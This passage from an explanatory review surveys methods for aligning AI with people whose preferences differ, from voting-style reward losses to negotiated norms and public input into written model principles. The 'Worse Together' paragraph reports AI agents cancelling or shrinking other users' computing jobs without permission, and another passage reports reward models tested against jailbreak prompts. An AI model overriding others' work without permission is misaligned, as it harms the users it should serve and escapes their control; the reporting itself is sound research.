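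The guarantee also holds with a drift penalty, if one compares the result with the best policy that drifts no further from the starting model. In the earlier example where RLHF learned to give the worse response, *b*, Nash learning would choose *a*, which wins about 71% of direct comparisons with *b*. Nash learning's advantage is likely to be smaller when the comparisons come from the starting model's own responses, because RLHF then has a much better guarantee.

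### Intensity and inconsistency

A rule with a good worst-case guarantee can still give poor results in particular cases. In the first population, the lottery gives A, although B has a much higher average utility. The 55 people in the majority lose only 0.1 if they get B, while the other 45 lose everything if they get A. Majority rules don't take into account how strongly people prefer one option to another.

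Their supporters can answer that no rule can use intensity that the comparisons don't record. Noisier choices would record some of it. At η = 5, the majority in the first population would often choose B by mistake, because they like it almost as much as A, and B would beat A about 65% of the time. In the second population, A would beat B about 66% of the time. Both the lottery and the standard loss would pick the response with the higher average utility in each population.

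Another objection is that lotteries make a system inconsistent. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and so may one person who asks twice. This would be unacceptable for a question about a drug dose, and awkward for a company that has to explain its policy. However, apart from ties, the lottery varies its answer only when no response is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Language models also vary their answers already. Developers could keep one user's answer stable by making the random choice once and storing it, though different users could still get different answers.

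Munos and colleagues argue that mixing can make a system more stable in another sense. They describe three types of people whose preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the lottery gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. RLHF without a drift penalty always gives one response, and a small shift in the population can change which one. A penalty reduces this contrast. Starting from equal probabilities, RLHF at λ = 0.2 would give the responses about 39%, 28% and 33% of the time, because their scores are nearly equal.

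Lotteries also handle exact copies well, since adding a duplicate response doesn't change how often the policy gives that answer. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still affect the result, however similar they are.

### Putting majority rules into a reward model

Some developers need a single score for each response, for example because their software already trains on one. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the usual procedure and replace the loss. One of their losses imitates Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgments. Among the 100 people, each of whom makes three comparisons, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with 90 judgments and B, A, C with 100, so A comes first. Let Δ be the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is

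σ(−Δ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the curve sharper. This is near 0 if the reward ranks the pair correctly and near 1 if it doesn't, so the total roughly counts mistakes. Their other loss imitates Copeland's rule:

−tanh(b(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (c/2)Δ².

The first term levels off at a rate set by b once a response is clearly ahead, and the second keeps the scores from growing without limit.

An and colleagues prove that the smoothed count of wins in the Copeland version approaches Copeland's count, but it counts wins according to the learned scores rather than the population's votes, so the method doesn't quite implement Copeland's rule. When the first term is very sharp and the penalty very small, the loss counts disagreements, which is Kemeny's objective. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give the same ranking when majorities don't form a cycle or tie, so the distinction matters mainly when they do.

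With both losses, the curve is nearly flat when the reward ranks a pair very wrongly, so training gets little signal to correct the mistake. The standard loss doesn't have this problem. The Kemeny loss also keeps falling as the gap between two responses' scores widens, even if the majority is only 55%. Policy training magnifies these gaps, so a narrow majority could have almost as much effect as a unanimous one.

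An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five to nine responses, each with its own score. The Kemeny loss came much closer to Kemeny's ranking than the standard loss did. The Copeland loss found Copeland's winner when there was a stable majority but was sensitive to near-ties. An and colleagues didn't train a language model or study small samples.

### Enforcing agreement directly

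Another approach is to specify which preferences the reward must respect, then solve for scores that comply. Ge and colleagues' method fills the ranking from the top. It considers responses in Copeland's order and accepts one only if some linear reward can put it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The method respects unanimous preferences and majority preferences that don't form a cycle, but it may return nothing if no linear reward fits all the unanimous preferences.

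Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by adding a small correction to each response's linear score. In the earlier example, everyone likes medium length best, which a reward based only on length can't express. If three responses have lengths of 0, 1 and 2 and are scored by length, adding 1.001 to the middle one's score produces 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts it first. The method finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except the majority preferences it drops to break cycles.

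The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so developers can apply only the linear part of the reward to new responses, and that part has no guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues' second version therefore also penalises pairs that the linear part gets wrong. This is the method from the earlier comparison on the Habermas Machine data. Its linear part reversed 1.39% of all the required preferences used for fitting, which is 92% fewer than the standard loss (17.51%) and slightly fewer than the first version (1.59%). Fitting took about 12 minutes for the second version, 5 for the first and 50 for the standard loss.

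The constraints control how responses are ranked but barely restrict the gaps between their scores. In the experiments, a preferred response had to score only 0.00001 higher than the alternative. At λ = 0.2, a gap that small would make the preferred response only 0.005% more likely relative to its starting probability. Developers would therefore need to rescale the scores or require larger gaps before training a policy.

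Changing the training data is less effective at preserving majority preferences than unanimous ones. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward can contradict majority preferences that don't form a cycle, even when the comparisons are evenly spread and of equal length.

### Matching rules to situations

The choice depends on what developers know about people's utilities and on which losses they are willing to accept.

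| Situation | Rule to consider | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the groups, and gains for some may offset losses for others | Average utility | Whether the groups' utilities share a unit and their answers are equally reliable |
| A system must not serve any group badly | Worst-off group, or a milder priority | Whether each group has enough data and a common reference point |
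| Broad approval matters, but the groups' scales aren't comparable | Nash welfare | The reference point for measuring each group's gains |
| The comparisons are anonymous and come from other models, and answers may vary | Maximal lottery, through Nash learning | The cost of training, and whether a narrow majority should decide |
| Majorities should decide, and the software needs one score per response | A Kemeny-style loss or majority constraints | Whether each pair has enough judgments, and how large the score gaps are |
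| A few principles or people must never be overruled when they all agree | Unanimity constraints | Reversals on responses outside the training data |
| Everyone gets the same answer, and broad acceptability is enough | The standard loss | Near-copies, and whether the candidates include a good compromise |

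## Keeping several rewards instead of one

All of these rules give everyone the same policy. Developers can instead keep several rewards and decide later how to use them. Among the 100 people in the earlier example, 55 like A best and 45 like B best. If a system could give each person their favourite, everyone would have a utility of 1 in both populations. The best single response averages 0.945 in one population and 0.91 in the other. Developers also wouldn't have to compare one group's utilities with the other's.

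### Three aims

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems for people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- **Overton pluralism.** The system presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
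- **Steerable pluralism.** The system answers from a perspective that the user specifies, such as one that gives priority to people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three options, so do its answers.

Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users may choose, or which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance, and that matching a population reproduces harmful opinions as often as they occur in that population.

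Matching is more useful for simulating a survey than for serving individuals. In the example, giving A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, regardless of who asks, produces an average utility of only 0.73 in either population. Matching the overall share can also hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the groups gets the overall share of 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

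Training can bring a model's answers closer to a population's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model to match the share of Americans choosing each answer in opinion surveys. On new questions, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the model's randomness alone reduced it to 0.17. But a version trained on answers from a game show became worse at creative tasks, and Jo concludes that such side effects are hard to predict.

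### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose work on Borda scores came up earlier, propose keeping one reward model but recording disagreement in it. In their method, distributional preference learning, each response has a range of possible scores. The simplest version gives response y an average score μ(y) and a spread s(y), and assumes that

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

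where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Training fits the averages and spreads to people's choices in the same way as the standard loss. If y is one point ahead and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both spreads are 2, it falls to 64%.

A second version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed scale, so it can reproduce the example exactly. A has a high score with probability 0.55 and a low one with probability 0.45, while B always scores in between and C always scores slightly below B. The wide spread of A's scores shows that it is divisive.

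Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, without telling the reward model which aim each comparison served. With the simpler version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method had therefore detected conflicting judgments in the combined data.

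They then tested the rewards on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. To score each response cautiously, they used the 1st percentile of its range of scores instead of the average.

| Reward trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Matched people's helpfulness judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
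| Average and spread, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scale | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scale, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the caution, both versions did worse than the standard reward, so the improvement came entirely from the caution. Caution makes sense when a low score signals danger, but when the score only reflects a difference in taste, it makes the system avoid anything that some people dislike. The system would choose B in the example, and a bland film review over a sharp one.

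The method also doesn't record which people like which responses, and it treats the scores of two responses as independent. With three independent scores, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can't all exceed about 62%, so the method can't reproduce the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities.

### A mixture that matches the comparisons

A set of three complete rewards, one for each ranking, can reproduce that cycle. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward in a set a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the rewards that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it.

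Two rewards are enough for the 100 people:

| Comparison | Reward 1: A, B, C (weight 0.55) | Reward 2: B, C, A (weight 0.45) | Mixture | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Yes | No | 55% | 55% |
| A over C | Yes | No | 55% | 55% |
| B over C | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The single reward from the standard loss predicts 37%, 73% and 82% for the same comparisons.

A few rewards can approximately match the preferences of even a large population. Suppose developers could pick k people at random and copy each one's reward. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error in that share would be p(1 − p)/k, or at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. In practice, developers don't know anyone's full reward, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect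 match from the comparison rates alone is computationally intractable in general.

They therefore use an approximate method that trains one reward on the observed shares, trains another on the remaining errors, readjusts the weights and repeats. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained sets of eight rewards on four datasets with several judgments per comparison. The baseline was an ideal single reward that always sided with the majority. On new prompts, two to four rewards were enough to match the shares better than this baseline on every dataset, and gains tapered off after about six.

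The baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because it predicts 100% support for every majority choice. In the example, its average squared error is 0.135, compared with 0.032 for the predicted probabilities of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. The largest dataset also used other reward models' judgments in place of people's.

It is less clear that the learned rewards represent distinct viewpoints. When Halpern and colleagues asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five rewards all selected cautious answers that differed mainly in tone and emphasis. Comparison rates also don't identify a unique set of viewpoints, as the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers showed.

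Once developers have trained a policy on each reward, they can pursue any of the three aims. They can show all the policies' answers, let the user select a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

### Personal rewards from shared components

Learning a separate reward for every person would take more answers than most people will give. Many methods therefore assume that people's rewards are different combinations of a few shared components. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones. If one component measures formality, a few answers from each user could show whether that user's weight on it should be positive or negative.

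Some earlier methods need to know which judgments came from the same person. A method from October 2026, by Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, can learn the components without this information:

1. A neural network turns each recorded run of a robot or vehicle into an embedding.
2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected run's embedding from the preferred run's.
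3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The method keeps both orientations of each direction, because some people want more of a quality and others less.
4. A new user compares some runs. Directions that predict the user's answers well get larger weights.
5. The weighted directions form the user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

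Kalra and colleagues compared their method with a pooled reward and with variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method that uses annotators' identities. They also tested a version of their method that uses identities. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as reaching a particular target or opening a microwave.

| Task and measure | Pooled reward | VPL | New method with identities | New method without identities |
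|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, four targets: choices predicted | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Robot arm, four targets: average return | 16.7 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Kitchen robot, two tasks: choices predicted | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen robot, two tasks: success rate | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Kitchen robot, four tasks: choices predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
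| Kitchen robot, four tasks: success rate | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

Without identities, the method predicted 72% of choices in the hardest kitchen, but its policies succeeded only 5% of the time. Predicting choices between recorded runs is evidently much easier than producing a reward that can train a robot. Each new user also had to answer 180 comparisons in that kitchen, although 30 were enough in a driving task.

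In the driving task, personalisation made a user who cared only about avoiding collisions worse off. That user's average score fell from −6.3 under the pooled reward to −11.0 under the new method with identities and −20.5 without them. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the data contained too little variety in cautious driving.

### Talking to people about what they want

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) try to learn more from each answer. They argue that people in an unfamiliar situation often work out their preferences only by thinking about examples. In their system, a person comments on a few varied examples of behaviour. A language model suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they might consider, and the person responds. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. Finally, a language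 model reads the whole conversation and judges new behaviour on the person's behalf.

In one study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for a simulated apple picker working near others' orchards. They mentioned 12 features between them, such as staying in one's own section, and only two participants used the same set. In another study, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's own labels. The apple-picker scores are adjusted for unequal numbers of each label.

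| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same examples and explanations, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue was most useful when people disagreed and data were scarce. In the apple study, it took about 16 minutes and used four examples per person. In the car study, where participants agreed more, both kinds of network did better than the dialogue, though they had 30 labels per person and the dialogue used six examples. When the networks worked from images, the pooled one scored 77% and the individual ones 67%.

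The car study had nine participants, so the size of the dialogue's advantage there is very uncertain. The system used GPT-3.5, so its absolute scores are probably out of date. A more lasting concern is that the system's suggestions led some participants to change their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as useful reflection, but a system that suggests criteria can also steer people towards them.

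### Leaving the trade-off for later

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training. The reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective or stakeholder, and training can produce a set of policies instead of one. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that people can then choose a policy when they need it, and switch without retraining if their preferences change.

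The robotaxi company's three options are an example of such a set. Moving from fast routing to quiet routing, and then to quiet, slow driving, helps residents and makes passengers worse off at each step, so the company would keep all three. Under a weighted average, fast routing scores highest if passengers have more than 40% of the weight, quiet routing if they have between 33% and 40%, and quiet, slow driving if they have less than 33%.

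A weighted average can miss reasonable compromises. If quiet routing gave residents 0.48 instead of 0.50, no choice of weights would select it, even though neither alternative would be better for both groups. Many multi-objective methods therefore allow curved utility functions, which can select such a policy but complicate training.

Most of this research handles only two to four objectives, so giving each stakeholder a separate objective is practical only for small groups. For large language models, Vamplew and colleagues describe an approach that needs less computation. It trains a copy of the model for each objective and blends the copies' parameters in the desired proportions.

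Ordinary comparisons hide these trade-offs by making people choose between, say, a faster drive and a safer one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two drives are incomparable, and uses those answers to infer several scores. It proves that any model meeting some natural requirements has a non-convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

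### Wrong guesses and narrow views

Personalisation can do harm if the system misjudges what someone wants. In the first population, the 45 people who like B best get nothing from A. If the system gave more than about 11% of people the other group's favourite, giving everyone B would be better on average. In the second population, giving everyone A would be better once the error rate passed about 15%. Accuracy scores of 65% to 80% for predicting comparisons don't measure this error rate directly, but they give little reason to be confident that it would be low enough.

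Getting enough data from each person is difficult. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested personal rewards on Reddit summaries with 50 comparisons from each new user, far more than most chatbot users would volunteer. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) instead uses a profile of each user's content, with no comparisons, and does about as well as VPL. Both were judged by how closely the chosen text overlapped with a reference text, which is only a rough measure of user satisfaction.

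Group labels are another shortcut, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes. As the earlier toxicity ratings showed, people in the same demographic group often disagree. Dividing people more finely leaves fewer answers in each group, so the estimates become less reliable. Letting users choose a style or perspective would usually be safer than inferring one from their age or nationality.

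A system can model its users' views accurately and still serve them badly by repeating those views. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of rewards partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, though they didn't test this. Developers could personalise the tone of an answer about car-free streets while still including the main opposing arguments. This combines steerable and Overton pluralism, and users would control only part of the answer.

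### Decisions that affect other people

If every robotaxi passenger could choose the route, all of them would choose fast routing, and residents would get 0.3 on every trip. Personal rewards would serve each passenger perfectly but would not address the conflict between passengers and residents.

When a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, it has to respond in one way, even if its stakeholders would prefer different responses. Some philosophers have considered letting each owner choose the car's ethical settings. One objection is that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner may prefer a car that protects its passengers first, but everyone could be worse off if all cars did so. This is an argument for one mandatory setting. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. But even without them, designers'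 choices influence what the car does in an emergency.

Similar problems arise when each person has their own AI agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave groups of 4 to 16 simulated researchers a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. In larger groups, many agents never acted. Agents based on some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

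Adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value raised the separate agents' results above the single agent's in groups of four and eight. This evidence is indirect, because Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents requests in words and didn't train them on personal rewards, but it suggests that separate representation works better with a shared rule for settling conflicts.

### When separate rewards resolve a conflict

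Separate rewards can remove a conflict between users' preferences if each user can get a different output, that output mainly affects the user who gets it, and the system reliably identifies what each user prefers. The length and formality of a chatbot's answers often meet these conditions. A user's personal reward for writing eviction letters does not, because the tenant bears the consequences.

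Even with separate rewards, developers need a vote, a welfare measure or some other rule to choose an action that affects several people. Keeping the rewards separate until then can be useful, because developers can see who would lose under each rule and change the rule without collecting every judgment again. A robotaxi could let passengers choose the cabin temperature and how gently it accelerates on an empty road, but the distance it leaves when passing a cyclist should follow a rule that also accounts for the cyclist's interests.

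## Agreeing on written principles instead of combining preferences

A robotaxi company could decide how much room its cars should leave cyclists by scoring each distance for passengers and for cyclists, then combining the scores. Alternatively, passengers, cyclists and the city could agree on a minimum distance and write it down. Some philosophers and AI researchers favour the second approach for AI systems in general, because they think preferences are the wrong starting point, however they are combined. OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models partly to follow written documents about how the models should behave. Both companies have asked the public for advice on these documents, but company staff still decide what goes into them.

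### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences have gaps. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom, and may find neither option better. The options aren't tied, because if they were equally good, a slightly nicer flat in the new country would make moving the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't. Giving each option a single score can't represent such a gap, because if neither scores higher, their scores must be equal, and any small improvement to one puts it ahead.

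Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it puts one option above another without giving a reason. People form preferences by judging the options against richer values, such as honesty, humour or health, and deciding how to trade those values off in the particular case. A system that learns only the final ranking has little information about what people would prefer in a different case.

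Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from a public dataset. A user complains of "a flurk in my glooben", and both responses politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer response, so a reward model might learn to favour length or detail. But the annotator's written explanation was mostly about tone. The shorter response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English.

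Finally, preferences don't determine what a system in a particular role ought to do. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it leaves out the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the holders might deserve a veto, which averaging users' enjoyment could never produce.

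They add that annotators in RLHF mostly don't report their own preferences. Annotators answer questions such as which response is more helpful or less harmful, so they are applying a standard, which the reward model learns to approximate. On this view, disagreement needs different treatment, because some annotators may apply the standard badly. If most annotators miss an antisemitic trope, the people it targets probably understand the harm better. Giving everyone's answer equal weight would then be unjust, and it would also treat less reliable answers as equally good evidence of what is harmful.

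Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Developers could also answer much of the complaint about gaps and missing reasons with better data, by letting annotators choose "neither", keeping several scores, or asking people to explain their choices. Better data is less help with the point about roles, because no amount of detail about what users want determines what they may have at someone else's expense.

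### Norms that stakeholders negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would follow an agreed ideal of good assistance, which might include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard personal choices to the user and refusing to harm others. This view is contractualist, meaning it justifies rules by agreement. It doesn't require people to share a scale for ranking every outcome or developers to be unusually benevolent, provided that everyone gains from cooperating.

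Whether everyone gains depends on the starting point. If the robotaxis from the earlier example already use fast routing, a switch to quiet routing lowers passengers' utility from 0.9 to 0.6, so they have no reason to agree. If negotiations instead start from a city without robotaxis, where both groups have a utility of 0.4, residents would reject fast routing, which gives them 0.3. Both groups would gain from quiet routing, which gives passengers 0.6 and residents 0.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that agreements need fair conditions. They lean towards requiring reasons that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, but don't work out what those reasons would be.

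They also consider what happens if stakeholders can't agree. When a system barely affects anyone else, each party can simply run its own. In more dangerous cases, people may at least negotiate minimal safety standards. Developers could also use norms that people *would* agree to, without an actual negotiation. This last suggestion is the least reassuring, since whoever works out the hypothetical agreement is in effect choosing the norms.

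The philosopher Iason Gabriel has defended a related position. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling present alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and would align AI with principles that result from a fair process. They criticise the ideas that AI should follow human intentions or should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both ideas give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that neither justifies the system's behaviour to the people it affects.

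A claim is something a person is entitled to ask for, which may differ from what they want most. In the eviction letter example, the landlord might have a fair claim to assistance with a lawful letter, and the tenant a fair claim not to be misled about their rights. Neither the landlord's wish to mislead the tenant, however strong, nor the tenant's wish that no letter be sent would then count, whereas a welfare measure would weigh both. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly appeals to principles that set the proper scope of each party's claims, and accepts that these may vary with local customs and the system's use.

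*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) used experiments to test one way of choosing principles impartially. Participants picked a principle for an AI assistant, some without knowing their own position in the group. Those who didn't know their position more often favoured the worst-off, and more often stood by their choice on reflection. However, the preference for the worst-off disappeared in one study that labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. People's choice of principles evidently depends on presentation, much as their comparisons of responses do.

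### Principles still need choosing, interpreting and weighing

Written principles can still conflict. If people propose more principles than a document can hold, someone has to choose among them, and Arrow's theorem applies to ranking principles by vote just as it does to ranking responses. Someone must then apply the chosen principles to cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who have to turn abstract rules into decisions. When two principles favour different responses, an annotator who picks one response also decides which principle matters more, usually without recording it. The paper measures these implicit priorities in two preference datasets, and argues that alignment risks becoming arbitrary if they stay hidden.

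Written principles also leave room for interpretation when language models apply them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate how strongly texts expressed particular values, from −10 to 10, using 10,000 texts for each value. In 48% of cases the sign flipped between models, so that one rated a text as supporting a value and another rated it as opposing that value. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. This is a small problem for critics of preferences, because even the richer values they want to use are easier to measure by comparison.

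Developers can reduce this freedom by writing more. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle every case. So when honesty and warmth conflict, the Spec tells the model to be polite but not to tell white lies. It also includes example prompts with acceptable and unacceptable responses. For instance, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Each example settles a dispute about values, so who writes the document matters more as it gets more detailed.

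### Two attempts to ask the public

Anthropic's staff wrote the company's early constitution and acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role. In 2023 the company asked the public to contribute. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes how about 1,000 Americans helped choose rules for a chatbot. The organisers wanted a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, where they could vote on existing statements or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, so a typical participant voted on only a small fraction of the statements.

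Participants agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two groups with different opinions. They disagreed, for example, about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and whether it should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. To draft the constitution, the researchers favoured statements with support in both groups, scoring each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. If 95% of this group and 40% of the other support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement supported by 80% of each group scores 0.64, so it ranks higher. Like Nash welfare, the product makes it difficult for a large group to outvote a small one.

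*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the developer's own. The first showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer. However, lower bias on a benchmark doesn't show that the participants would have recognised the model's behaviour as what they had asked for.

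For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples instead of proposing rules. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored the marking criteria provided and added some of their own. Three of the responses represented different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

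The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would have achieved 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording. Running the same model without the Spec would help separate the two.

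OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But having a researcher read every response won't work with many more participants.

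The proposals then went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Changes to the Spec's highest-level rules were the least likely to be adopted. Reviewers considered risks that the study couldn't reveal, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. This was a reasonable concern, since someone ranking four responses to one prompt has no particular reason to think about millions of conversations. Still, the company kept the final say on the contested subjects where the public most often disagreed with it.

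OpenAI lists other limitations. It chose the prompts, every participant had to read English, and people judged each issue without weighing it against other principles. The study focused on views participants shared, so it did little to resolve their disagreements. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It concedes that the process may not seem legitimate enough because people find its many automated steps hard to interpret.

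### Who decides the text in 2026

At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Members of the public can send feedback, and OpenAI credits them with many changes since the first version in 2024, but they have no vote. Users do have some control over how the rules apply to them, because the Spec distinguishes hard rules, such as limits on dangerous help, from defaults that users and developers can override. For example, a user can generally ask the model to insult them as a joke, and it will.

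Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a longer document that explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions. Anthropic calls this document, *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic names Claude as the constitution's primary audience. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the text, as did several Claude models. Anthropic had already trained those models, so their contributions can't replace those of an independent public.

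Anthropic also asks users what they want from AI. According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries answered, and many hoped for more time for life outside work. Their answers are useful background for writing a constitution, but they don't settle what a model should do when two people's claims conflict.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few decision-makers still make most of the important choices in AI development. They would let the public help decide more than the principles, including whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, which data to use, how to label them and what to train for. Many of those affected aren't experts, so advocacy groups or regulators might represent them. The public would also decide how much weight each group gets at each stage, perhaps through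 a deliberative council with expert advisers. The paper offers a way to describe and evaluate such arrangements but doesn't test one.

### Building a constitution from people's reasons

Even a company that wanted to hand over the drafting would have to turn thousands of overlapping comments into a usable document. Bell and colleagues propose a method for this, Grounded Constitutional AI, which merges statements and never merges people's scores. It uses two kinds of text. One is the reasons that annotators gave for preferring particular responses. The other is what participants in the PRISM project wrote about the principles AI should follow in general. The method has four steps:

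1. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more general principles. "Be friendly and uplifting" and "remember past conversations" become separate principles even if one person wrote both.
2. Software turns the principles into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single candidate.
4. The method scores the candidates and keeps the best. Candidates from annotators' reasons score well if they predict people's choices, and those from general statements score well if they are close to the centre of opinion.

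The annotators' reasons and the PRISM statements complement each other. Annotators rarely mention a principle that the model already follows, because nothing in the conversation reminds them of it. Their reasons were mostly about whether responses were direct, correct and helpful. People mentioned fairness, safety and tone much more often in the PRISM statements, which they wrote before talking to any model.

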